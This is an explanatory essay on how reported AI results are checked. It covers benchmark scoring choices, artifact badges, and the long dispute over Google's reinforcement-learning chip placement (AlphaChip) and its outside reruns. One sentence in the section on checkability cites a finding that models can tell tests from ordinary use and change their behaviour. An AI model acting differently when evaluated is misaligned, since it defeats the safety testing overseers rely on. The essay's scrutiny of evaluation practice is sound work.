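# Reproducibility disputes in AI for science, and how far to trust AI labs' own capability evaluations

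## What it means to check a reported AI result

AI results usually reach the public as claims about performance, such as the share of scans in which a program finds a disease or the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. Other people can check these claims by trying to get the same result. In AI for science, which applies machine learning to problems in fields such as engineering, chemistry and medicine, others have tried to reproduce several prominent results and either failed or got weaker results. The best-documented dispute concerns Google's 2021 claim that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, places the components of a computer chip at least as well as human experts.

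The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called labs, also publish results, mostly about their own products. A lab tests its model, grades the answers and reports the score, and outsiders often lack the means to repeat the test.

### Reproduction and replication

A *reproduction* runs the original code on the original data to see whether it gives the reported result. A *replication* tests the same claim with a new implementation, new data or both. Suppose a hospital in Lyon reports that its program detects pneumonia in 92% of the X-rays that show it. A team in Leeds that runs the hospital's program on the same X-rays is attempting a reproduction. A team in Osaka that writes its own program from the published description and tests it on its own patients' X-rays is attempting a replication.

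These terms are not used consistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, used them the other way round until its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions to match other sciences. *FSE 2021 Artifact Evaluation Track* (Abrahão, Mendez and Louridas, 2021), a set of rules for a software engineering conference, gave the new definitions in a table and the old ones two pages later.

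If Leeds cannot reproduce Lyon's 92%, the most likely explanation is that some of the data, code or instructions are missing. According to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a number of systematic attempts to rerun published computations failed more than half the time, mainly because researchers had given too little detail about data, code and workflow. Materials can also become unavailable after publication. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that CORE-Bench, a test that asks AI systems to reproduce published papers from their code and data, lost one of its tasks because the link to a paper's dataset had stopped working. The dead link has no bearing on whether that paper was right. A successful rerun doesn't prove much either, since a mistake in the Lyon code would produce the same wrong 92% in Leeds.

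A failure in Osaka is harder to interpret. If the new program finds only 80% of the cases, Lyon's claim may be wrong, or Osaka's copy may be faulty, perhaps because the published description left out a step. The patients and X-ray machines may also differ, in which case both figures are correct and Lyon's claim applies to fewer settings than it seemed to. The National Academies hold that one failed replication does not conclusively refute a result, and that one successful replication does not guarantee that it is correct.

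Testing each program on the other team's X-rays can separate these explanations. If the Lyon program also drops to 80% on the Osaka X-rays, the trouble lies in the change of patients or machines. If the Osaka program does badly on the Lyon X-rays, where the original did well, the copy or the description is suspect. The first test needs Lyon's code and the second needs its X-rays. If the Lyon team shares neither, each side can go on blaming the other's work.

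### Evaluations, benchmarks and system cards

A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI model can do, such as solving mathematics problems or finding software flaws. A *safety evaluation* is a test used to argue that a model is safe enough, for example because it lacks a dangerous ability or because its safeguards hold. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule that many groups use to compare models. Two common ones are GPQA-Diamond, with 198 multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 programming tasks. When a lab releases a model, it usually reports its evaluations in a document called a *system card*.

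*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive claims (the model got so many questions right) from normative ones (the model is safe enough to release). People can use the same test to make either kind of claim, but a normative claim needs more support. To check a claim that testers found no help with biological weapons "above threshold", an outsider needs the testing procedure, the threshold and the reason for choosing it. According to the paper, labs almost never publish the procedure or the reason.

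In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was no more capable overall than its earlier Claude Fable 5 and showed no new worrying properties related to alignment. It had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk" (roughly, a low risk that the model acts against its makers' intentions). A reader who accepts the judgement about Opus 5 is trusting both Anthropic's tests and its interpretation of the results.

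Labs, regulators and buyers all have to decide whether to accept reported AI results. Labs use these results to decide on releases. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that many of the claims in those frameworks serve to justify release decisions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, as *Best Practice* (2026) notes. That guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. NIST, the US standards agency, counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026). It also wrote there that consistent practices for reproducible evaluation "are only beginning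 to emerge".

### Six choices behind one score

Suppose a lab announces that its new model scored 60% on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The example and all its numbers are invented. At least six choices went into that score, and each alternative figure below is the score with one of them changed and the other five kept the same.

**Checkpoint.** During training, labs save successive versions of a model, called *checkpoints*. The lab tested one saved six weeks before release, then trained the model further, partly to make it refuse dangerous requests. The version that customers get scores 57%. A tester who requests the right model by name may still not reach it. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that when outsiders tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters blocked some of the test prompts and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

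**Test questions.** Twenty of the 500 tasks would not run on the lab's machines, so it ran the other 480. The model solved 288, which is 60% of 480, or 57.6% of 500 if the missing tasks count as failures. Real labs also leave tasks out. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, records that OpenAI reported results on 477 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. The wording around each question can also differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, looked at four popular programs for administering GPQA-Diamond and found a different prompt in each. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, varying the prompt and the randomness setting moved one model's average between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance alone could explain on a test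 of 198 questions.

A **scaffold** is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps during a test. The lab used its own scaffold. The score is 48% in a plain scaffold, where the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Scaffolds can change scores this much, but not consistently. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark makers' standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, measured how long a task models can manage and found no advantage for either tool over METR's default scaffolds. So a reader cannot correct for an unknown scaffold by adding or subtracting a few points.

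**Computing budget.** The lab allowed two hours per task. With half an hour, the model scores 52%. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they generate while working out an answer. More effort generally brings a better score at a higher cost. A tester can use the wrong setting without knowing it. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss through a service that passes requests on to other companies, the effort setting never reached one of those companies, so the "low", "medium" and "high" runs performed alike. The machine running the test matters too. Anthropic ran one benchmark under six different resource settings after noticing that a brief spike in memory use could end an otherwise successful run if the machine had no memory to spare.

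The **grader** is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Here automatic tests passed 288 solutions. An experienced programmer reads them and rejects 12, which leaves 276 out of 480, or 57.5%. On CORE-Bench, the automatic grader made the opposite error, marking valid answers wrong on eight tasks. After the benchmark's makers regraded those tasks by hand and dropped the task with the dead link, the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. They had missed the flaws earlier because the best systems scored around 20% when they built the test, and hardly any got far enough to find a correct solution that the grader was not built to accept.

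**Combining attempts.** This choice moves the invented score furthest. The lab let the model try each of the 480 tasks four times. The model solved 192 tasks on every attempt, 96 tasks on exactly one attempt in four, and the other 192 never. Three common rules turn the same record into three scores:

- Count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds (known as pass@4): (192 + 96) / 480 = 60%.
- Average over all attempts, so that each of the 96 tasks contributes a quarter: (192 + 24) / 480 = 45%.
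- Count a task only if most attempts succeed: 192 / 480 = 40%.

Labs change their scoring rules between releases. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI scored o1 by a vote over 64 answers per question and its successor, o3, by a vote over 8. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged over 5 attempts for one model, 25 for the next and 5 again after that. OpenAI's change is more serious because voting, like taking the best of several tries, changes what the score measures. Averaging over more attempts makes a score steadier without changing its expected value.

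Suppose an outsider reads that a model scored 60%, runs the released model once per task in a plain scaffold with a short time limit, and gets 30%. That result shows very little about whether the lab told the truth. A checkable claim would read something like "the checkpoint of 3 March solved 288 of these 480 tasks, in this scaffold, with two hours per task, according to the benchmark's automatic tests, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts passed." Published reports are often less specific. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) fills in a standard summary of the reported results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. The summary gives no metric for six of the model's eleven capability scores.

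A score that nobody can check may still be accurate. Epoch AI ran GPQA on models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared its results with the scores developers had reported. Most were close, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare, which is decent evidence against a blanket distrust of labs. But GPQA is a very simple benchmark, with fixed four-option questions, no elaborate scaffold and little for a grader to decide. The agreement is weaker evidence about programming tests, and weaker still about safety evaluations whose questions no outsider has seen.

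### Degrees of checkability

Computer science has a scheme for rating how checkable a result is. The ACM awards badges to papers based on the state of their artefacts, which are the code, data and other material needed to check the results. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, bases its own badges on the ACM's and defines them as follows.

| Badge | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The material is in a permanent public archive. It need not work. |
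| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | Reviewers found the material documented, relevant to the paper, reasonably complete and runnable. |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | The material is functional, and good enough in documentation and structure for others to build on. |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, at least partly with the authors' material. |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results without the authors' material. |

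The badges cover largely separate questions. An archive full of broken code can earn "Available", and so in principle can material that partly contradicts its own paper. Authors can also earn "Evaluated" by showing their artefacts to reviewers in confidence, without releasing them to the public. SPLASH's *Call for Artifacts*, from a programming conference held in October 2026, accepts licensing limits, special hardware and very long running times as reasons for an incomplete reproduction. It asks authors to state in advance how much a rerun's results may differ from the paper's, and gives the example of a paper that reports 970 of 1,031 tests passed when as few as 930 may pass on a slower machine.

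The hypothetical 60% score would earn no badge as announced. The lab could earn "Available" by archiving the tasks and the scaffold, and "Reproduced" by letting another team run the March checkpoint. It could not earn "Replicated", because the model is the lab's own material and no outsider can build the same one. A claim about a *method*, like Google's for chip placement, could earn "Replicated", because another group can implement the method from scratch and test it on other chips.

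The comparison between science disputes and lab scores is weak in other ways too. A lab that publishes its test questions risks *contamination*, which happens when the questions end up in the data used to train later models. Some safety tests contain material too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour in response, a problem that doesn't arise when checking a chip layout. Still, both kinds of result depend on what they are compared with, how much computing was used, what was withheld, and the test and how it was graded. The question is what we can learn from the science disputes about the scores labs report for themselves, and on which of these points the lessons no longer apply.

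## Google's chip placement claim and the attempts to reproduce it

In June 2021 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning program could lay out parts of a computer chip "in under six hours", with results "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They tested it on blocks (sections) of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips that run its AI models. Google has never released those blocks, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the result exactly. Outsiders have instead tested the claim on other chip designs, with mostly unfavourable results. The Google researchers have replied that these tests did not use their method properly.

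### How the method places a block

A block contains *macros*, large ready-made units such as memory arrays, and far more *standard cells*, small circuits such as logic gates. MemPool Group, one of the designs in this dispute, has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that they don't overlap and the cells and wires fit well around them. Engineers learn how good a placement really is only after other software has placed every cell and routed every wire. That takes a lot of computing, so placement programs use estimates that need less.

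The usual estimate of wire length is *half-perimeter wirelength*. For each wire, this is the width plus the height of the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the points the wire has to connect. Points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6) fit in a rectangle 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate for that wire is 8. The total over all wires tracks the routed length reasonably well, according to *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), a critique of the Google paper by a specialist in chip placement.

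Google's program repeats a cycle. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe it roughly like this:

1. The program divides the block's area into a grid and gathers the standard cells into clusters (about 800 of them for a small design).
2. A neural network puts the macros down one at a time, each centred on a grid cell.
3. When all the macros are down, a separate routine places the clusters. It treats the wires as springs and looks for positions where the pulls balance.
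4. A formula scores the layout. This *proxy cost* adds the wirelength to half the density (how crowded the components are) and half the congestion (how many wires compete for the same space). Lower is better.
5. The network gets the negative of the proxy cost as its reward, adjusts itself, and starts again.

On Ariane, a small open-source processor with 133 macros, one layout from Google's program had a wirelength score of 0.092, a density of 0.509 and a congestion of 0.829. Its proxy cost was therefore 0.092 + ½ × (0.509 + 0.829) = 0.761.

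Chip makers care about routed wirelength, power, area and timing, which commercial software reports after the macros are in place and it has placed the cells and routed the wires. Every signal on a chip has a deadline, and *slack* is the time it has to spare. *Worst negative slack* is how late the most overdue signal is, and *total negative slack* adds up the lateness across the chip. The proxy cost has no timing term, so minimising it can only improve timing indirectly.

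The network can also be trained on other blocks before it has to place a new one. For the *Nature* results, Google's researchers *pre-trained* it on 20 TPU blocks and tested it on five others. They compared its layouts with those of human engineers, RePlAce (a placement program from the University of California, San Diego) and *simulated annealing*. Annealing, a method from the 1980s, starts from some layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout and occasionally keeps ones that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a layout that no single change would improve. It accepts worse layouts less often as the run goes on.

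### What Google published and what it withheld

The *Nature* paper gave results for five blocks but not the number, size or shape of the macros in them. Markov also complains that it did not state how skilled the human designers were or how hard they had tried, and that it reported only proxy costs for annealing, not final chip metrics. He argues that Google put RePlAce at a disadvantage by giving it a few large clusters, when it was designed to place millions of separate cells. The Google researchers reply that they had corresponded at length with RePlAce's senior author, Andrew Kahng, to get the settings right.

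The six-hour figure excludes pre-training, which took 48 hours. Placing five blocks at six hours each, plus pre-training, takes 78 hours, or nearly 16 hours per block. A company that reuses the same network on dozens of blocks would average much closer to six. So the headline figure is fair for someone who already has a trained network but misleading otherwise.

The *Nature* paper also omitted a step that came to light later. Before clustering the cells, Google's program read in a rough placement of every component, which commercial software from Synopsys had produced. The lead authors confirmed the step and called it unimportant. Critics suspected that the commercial tool was responsible for some of the results credited to the neural network.

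### The dispute inside Google

Some of Google's own researchers doubted the result early on. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager, and several colleagues wrote a study, *Stronger Baselines*, using 17 public circuits and 20 TPU blocks. Few people outside the original team have had access to data like the TPU blocks. They gave simulated annealing two extra kinds of move and a better starting layout, and let it run for as long as the reinforcement learning program. By Markov's account, annealing usually produced better layouts in less time, and pre-training made little difference.

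Google declined to publish the study by Chatterjee's group. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), an internal committee decided in February 2022 that the study's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini led the *Nature* work, and Jeff Dean was its most senior author. They write that they gave the committee one-line scripts that produced much better reinforcement learning results than the draft reported, good enough to beat the draft's improved annealing. If so, Chatterjee's group had run the method badly. Outsiders can't check either account because the TPU blocks are secret.

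Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to throw out his claims of wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Chatterjee alleges that Google hyped its AI research to defraud shareholders and the public, Bloomberg (2023) reported. Google had already won dismissal of some other claims. The ruling addressed whether the case could continue, not whether the allegation is true or the chip placement method works. Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn statement by a Google investigator that Chatterjee admitted he had no evidence for his suspicion of fraud.

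### The code release and the first outside tests

Google began releasing its code in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. Before the release, another team at Google repeated the *Nature* results, first with the original code and then with its own implementation. In the previous section's terms, this was a reproduction followed by a replication. It is some evidence for the results, but the work was done inside Google, on data that nobody else has.

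The release was incomplete. The component that calculates the proxy cost and the one that places the clusters came only as binaries, which a computer can run but a person can't readily read. The 20 pre-training blocks and the pre-trained network were missing.

Kahng and his colleague Chung-Kuan Cheng tested the method anyway. Kahng had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary to accompany it, but he was also the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs Google said it had beaten. His group worked out what the two binaries did, wrote its own version of annealing from the description in *Stronger Baselines*, and asked Google's engineers many questions. In early 2023 the group reported that human experts, annealing and a commercial placer from Cadence mostly did better than Google's program. On Ariane, Google's program took about 32 hours, annealing 12.5 hours and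 the Cadence tool three minutes.

The group had trained the network from scratch on each design, with no pre-training. This was partly justified, because Google's engineers had written in the documentation that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than the pre-trained ones in the paper, and that they could not yet share the pre-trained network. But the test left out learning from earlier blocks, which the *Nature* paper had presented as the method's main attraction.

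Patrick Madden of Binghamton University added the San Diego results to a wirelength comparison he has kept for over 20 years. He told *Communications of the ACM* ("Updates Spark Uproar") that, averaged over 18 chips, layouts from Google's program needed 35% more wire than RePlAce's, and those from annealing needed 17% more. The comparison measures wirelength on mostly old public circuits, so the Google researchers would say it has little bearing on a modern TPU.

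### *Nature*'s investigation and Markov's critique

On 20 September 2023 the editors of *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that its performance claims were in question and that they were investigating. The next day the journal retracted Kahng's commentary. He had changed his assessment of the work since writing the commentary, according to the retraction notice described in Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*.

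The investigation ended well for Google. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor who told them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting" and that an addendum would be the best course. The addendum appeared that September, and the editors removed their warning without a public explanation. The addendum named the method AlphaChip and described steps that critics had found missing, including the use of a starting placement. Google also released a checkpoint of the network, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. This was the most useful outcome of the episode, because outsiders could finally test the method with pre-training.

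The journal's decision is some evidence that the original experiments took place as the paper described. It is weaker evidence about whether the method beats the alternatives, because the editors did not publish a new comparison and the addendum did not supply the blocks.

Markov published his critique in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024, after circulating it as a preprint for more than a year. He cross-checked *Stronger Baselines* against the San Diego results, adding no new experiments, and argued that two separate groups had reached the same conclusion. Goldie and colleagues object that Markov co-authored *Stronger Baselines* and did not disclose it, and that he works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. His April 2024 preprint does disclose the Synopsys job, as well as the fact that Kahng supervised his doctorate. The ACM, which publishes the magazine, has since put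 an expression of concern on the article, announcing an investigation into its content and the transparency of its disclosures. The notice was still there in 2026.

If Markov did help to write one of the two studies, his article is a less independent check than it appears. But he is not an author of the San Diego experiments, and the validity of their results does not depend on him.

Markov also points to an open macro placement contest in 2023, whose organisers scored entries on 198 hidden designs. The top six teams all used conventional optimisation without machine learning. Google did not enter, so the contest did not test AlphaChip. The scoring also penalised slow programs, which would have counted against AlphaChip.

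### Google's case

*That Chip Has Sailed* is mostly a reply to the 2023 tests, and several of its points are good ones.

Goldie and colleagues object mainly to testing AlphaChip without pre-training, which they compare to testing the Go program AlphaGo before it has seen a game of Go. In the *Nature* paper, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours on Ariane to approach what the pre-trained one produced in six. They add that the released code had always supported pre-training, because pre-training consists of running the same program on several designs.

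They also argue that the San Diego group used too little computing power. The group used 26 processes to collect experience for the network, compared with the *Nature* team's 512, and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), compared with 16. Later work by Google engineers had found that more GPUs gave faster training and better layouts.

They also thought the group had stopped training too early. On all four designs with published training curves, the program was either still improving when training stopped or had gone wrong partway through. Standard practice is to train a learning program until it stops improving.

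The San Diego test designs used older manufacturing processes (45 and 12 nanometres) than Google, which works at 7 nanometres and below. Below 10 nanometres, wiring becomes congested at lower densities, so the weights in the proxy cost that suit a new chip may not suit an old one. Goldie and colleagues also complained that they could not check the results themselves. The 12-nanometre designs were proprietary, and they say they had asked for the 45-nanometre files more than ten times since February 2024 without getting them.

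Google also uses AlphaChip in its own processors. Its engineers put 10 AlphaChip layouts into the TPU v5e, 15 into its successor, the v5p, and 25 into the next TPU, Trillium, plus 7 into Axion, a general-purpose processor. Goldie and colleagues report that the margin over human experts grew with each TPU generation. They also describe a blind study from May 2020, in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final chip metrics. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Licence terms forbid Google from publishing a fuller comparison.

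### The 2025 rerun

Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work, taking these objections into account. The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Transactions on Computer-Aided Design* accepted the new study in December 2025. Its acceptance also answered Google's complaint that the first study had not been reviewed.

This time they tested pre-training by starting from Google's own checkpoint and training it further on each test design. They also trained networks from scratch for comparison, and the results support part of Google's objection. On the two larger designs, MemPool Group and the four-core processor BlackParrot, Google's checkpoint gave a proxy cost 8% to 15% lower than training from scratch in the five cases where both runs finished. On MemPool Group, at both 45 and 12 nanometres, that was enough to move AlphaChip from behind annealing to ahead of it. So the 2023 tests probably understated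 the method's performance on large designs. On Ariane, the gain was only 1% or 2% in the 7- and 12-nanometre versions, and training from scratch took about as long as training from the checkpoint, not 48 hours against six.

The rerun used 256 collecting processes, about ten times as many as before but half of Google's 512, and 8 GPUs where Google had 16. Cheng and colleagues argue that the smaller setup slows training without making the layouts worse. They read a 2022 paper by Google engineers as showing that extra collectors only gather experience faster. The same paper recommends a setup with 8 GPUs because it can process 1,024 examples at a time, as the *Nature* setup did. Their runs completed about 0.9 training steps a second, compared with 2.3 in a log Google had posted, so they judged the runs by steps completed rather than by hours.

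That argument is untested, since nobody outside Google has published a run at full scale, but one good piece of evidence supports it. Google had posted its own best result for a 7-nanometre version of Ariane, a proxy cost of 0.787. The San Diego runs reached lower proxy costs, 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the checkpoint. They would be unlikely to beat Google's own figure if their setup had given the program too few resources.

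**Stopping early.** Google's instructions suggest 200 training iterations, and the rerun allowed 400. When training failed on a large design, the group retried up to twice before recording a failure. The exception was one case trained from scratch, which had three failed attempts of only 200 iterations each. Retries were necessary because two runs with the same design, machine and settings could end differently, with one learning normally and the other making no progress.

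The group has answered most of the objection that its test cases were old. It converted Google's public 7-nanometre Ariane design into standard formats, made versions of it two and four times as large, and moved its other designs to ASAP7, an open 7-nanometre academic research kit. But the converted Ariane files lack the timing and layout information needed for a full evaluation, so the group could measure only wirelength and proxy cost on them. ASAP7 allows a full evaluation, but no factory makes chips with it.

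Cheng and colleagues calculated the final scores with Google's binary rather than their own reimplementation of it. Their data and scripts are now public, apart from the proprietary parts of the 12-nanometre process. Several outsiders have replicated the annealing results.

Google had also objected to the Cadence placer, arguing that a closed commercial tool from years later might have built on AlphaChip. The group ran versions of the tool going back to 2019, before Google first posted its work, and got similar layouts from each. The new results do favour Google on the rough starting placement from commercial software. In 2023 the group had found that this placement improved wirelength by up to 10%, but in the rerun, removing it made no important difference.

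### The results

The table gives the figures for BlackParrot, which has 220 macros, in the 45-nanometre process. Cheng and colleagues calculate total computing by counting one GPU as ten ordinary processors (CPUs), as the *Nature* team did.

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Total negative slack (ns) | Hours | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, Google's checkpoint | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,487 | 64 | 21,507 |
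| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 11.2 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cadence placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | under 12 | – |

AlphaChip has much better timing than annealing here but a worse proxy cost. Both do worse than the human and the Cadence tool on wirelength and timing. AlphaChip also used 24 times as much computing as annealing. Part of that came from doubling the iterations to satisfy Google, but even half as much would be 12 times annealing's total. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

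Annealing had the best proxy cost in six of the nine combinations of three designs and three manufacturing processes. It beat AlphaChip by 9% to 17% on BlackParrot. On Ariane at 12 nanometres it won by 0.692 to 0.695, which is effectively a tie. AlphaChip beat annealing on MemPool Group, the design with the most cells. The researchers had capped annealing at 12 hours, so it ran only a quarter as many iterations there as on Ariane, and a longer run might have closed the gap. Annealing also had the shorter routed wire in seven of the nine cases.

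On total negative slack, AlphaChip beat annealing in six of the nine cases by the paper's count, though its results table appears to show five. When the group trained a network from scratch nine times on Ariane at 7 nanometres, using three random seeds, total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds. With that much noise and one run per method, even a lead in six of the nine cases could easily be luck, since a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in nine about a quarter of the time.

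The comparison with human experts is more lopsided, and it matters more because beating them was Google's main claim. On BlackParrot and MemPool Group, the human layout was better than AlphaChip's on every final metric in five of six cases. In the sixth, it was better on everything except standard-cell area, which differed by less than 0.1%. AlphaChip did better on the smaller Ariane design, where at 7 nanometres its wires were 14% shorter than the human expert's, although its timing was worse.

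Google had suggested that AlphaChip proved itself on large blocks, and its addendum said the method had been used in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. So the group tried the enlarged Ariane, which has 532 macros. Training from scratch failed, but starting from Google's checkpoint worked after 189 hours. Annealing then produced a layout with 12% less wire in 10 hours.

Cheng and colleagues call their differences statistically significant, but they report repeated AlphaChip runs only for the from-scratch version on a single design. They report essentially one result per design for the checkpoint version, so readers can trust the wide margins on BlackParrot but not the narrow ones.

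A program can do fairly well on proxy cost and badly on the finished chip because proxy cost only weakly predicts the final metrics. In the table, the human layout has the worst proxy cost and the best timing. The group took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane and checked whether those with a lower proxy cost also had better final metrics. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, proxy cost scored 0.40 for routed wirelength, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack. Goldie and colleagues had dismissed a similar finding in 2023, arguing that the correlation was weak but positive and that language models also learn from a noisy signal when they are trained to predict the next word. They also pointed out that the 2023 study had looked only at layouts with a low proxy cost. The rerun did too, and comparing only good layouts tends to hide a correlation. But a designer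 has to choose among good layouts, and proxy cost is not much help in making that choice.

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, a paper for a July 2026 conference. They write that reinforcement learning placers often fall short of expert quality, mainly because they optimise wirelength, while experts also weigh many other factors. Their remedy is to learn the reward from finished expert layouts. They did not test AlphaChip itself, so the paper supports the explanation but is not another replication.

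### What outsiders still cannot test

Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for placing the clusters. The San Diego group left it out of the main experiments to test the method as *Nature* had published it. That choice is sensible for judging the 2021 claim, but it means the rerun did not test AlphaChip as Google would use it today. The group did run some experiments with DREAMPlace after a reviewer suggested it, and posted them separately when the reviewers later advised leaving them out of the paper.

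The 20 pre-training blocks remain secret. Outsiders can use the network trained on them, but they can't repeat the training, vary the blocks or check how closely the blocks resembled the five test blocks. Training on near-copies of the test blocks would make the network look better than it is. Markov raises this possibility, and Goldie and colleagues reply that he has no evidence for it, though he couldn't have any without the blocks. When Cheng and colleagues followed Google's instructions to pre-train their own networks, training failed on the largest designs and on the more varied sets of pre-training blocks, and the networks that did train were worse than Google's.

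Google has also not published a comparison of its method with the strongest competing methods on public designs, using final chip metrics. The *Nature* paper did use a public design, Ariane, to show how pre-training speeds up learning, and a follow-up paper in 2021 used circuits from a public contest. When *Communications of the ACM* asked Google and its AI lab DeepMind for benchmark results in 2024, they did not provide any. "People cannot say the claims are wrong," the computer scientist Moshe Vardi told the magazine, but Google could have published the evidence.

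Google's researchers are holding back because no public design represents a cutting-edge chip. They are right that losing to other methods on ASAP7 would not prove that their method would lose on a TPU. But if it is as general as the *Nature* paper suggested, it should do well on ASAP7 too, and Google could easily test it there.

### Does production use settle the question?

Google's strongest reply is that its chips work. Goldie and colleagues call it absurd to think that the company would put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar project to prop up a research paper. They say that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after it was beating human experts on the metrics. This is persuasive up to a point. A method whose output engineers had to fix by hand every time would not have gone from 10 layouts to 25, and the engineers who adopted it had every reason to pick the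 better option. AlphaChip very likely produces usable layouts, and Google's engineers very likely preferred them to the alternatives for some TPU blocks.

That is a narrower claim than the one in dispute. The TPU team was choosing among the layouts it had. To conclude that AlphaChip is better than other methods, we would need to know how much time the human designers had, how well the engineers had set up the commercial tools, and whether anyone tried a well-built annealing program. Google has published none of this for its production blocks. The blind study from 2020 comes closest to an answer, since it compared final metrics and hid which method had produced which layout. But the published account is short, includes no layouts or measurements, and does not mention annealing.

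Google can easily spare 20,000 CPU-hours on a block, so using the method makes sense if it even slightly improves a chip that will be made in enormous numbers. That would be true even if annealing could find the same improvement with a twentieth of the computing. The workflow has also changed since 2021. Google has dropped the rough starting placement and now recommends DREAMPlace over the original way of placing clusters, so success in recent chips is evidence for the current system and only indirectly for the one described in *Nature*.

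Production use shows that AlphaChip is useful to Google, which some critics have been too reluctant to grant. It doesn't show that the method generally beats human experts and earlier software. The best public evidence on that question is the 2025 rerun, in which AlphaChip did clearly worse than human experts and the Cadence tool on large designs. It also tended to do worse than annealing, though less consistently. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction in any journal or conference. A good result from Google on the public 7-nanometre designs would considerably change this assessment.

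## What the result is compared with

Much of the argument over chip placement concerned the baselines, which ranged from human designers to simulated annealing. A new method can look impressive because it is compared with a *weak baseline*, meaning a poor method or a good one used badly. Every figure in the paper can still be accurate, so a successful reproduction won't reveal the problem.

### How a slowdown becomes a thousandfold speed-up

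Engineers simulate the flow of air or water by dividing space into a grid and calculating what happens in each cell, one small time step after another. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network trained on finished simulations can skip most of these steps and predict the result.

The figures in this example are invented.

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned solver | 0.1 s | 2% |
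| Standard solver, fine grid | 100 s | 0.1% |
| Standard solver, coarse grid | 0.05 s | 2% |

The researchers trained the learned solver on data from the fine grid, so they compare its speed with the fine grid's and report a thousandfold speed-up. But nearly all of the fine grid's 100 seconds are needed only for accuracy that the learned solver doesn't provide. An engineer who can accept a 2% error would use the coarse grid, which takes 0.05 seconds. The learned solver takes twice as long for the same accuracy. Comparing with the fine grid would also make the coarse grid 2,000 times faster, although the two are the same program with different settings.

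### The survey of fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how often this happens in published research. They looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a stand-in for speed, with that of a standard method. Their search, which ended in April 2023, covered the publication lists of 258 researchers and the papers that cite two key articles. They picked out 358 papers for closer reading and kept 82. They left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique already known to be slower than standard methods on these problems.

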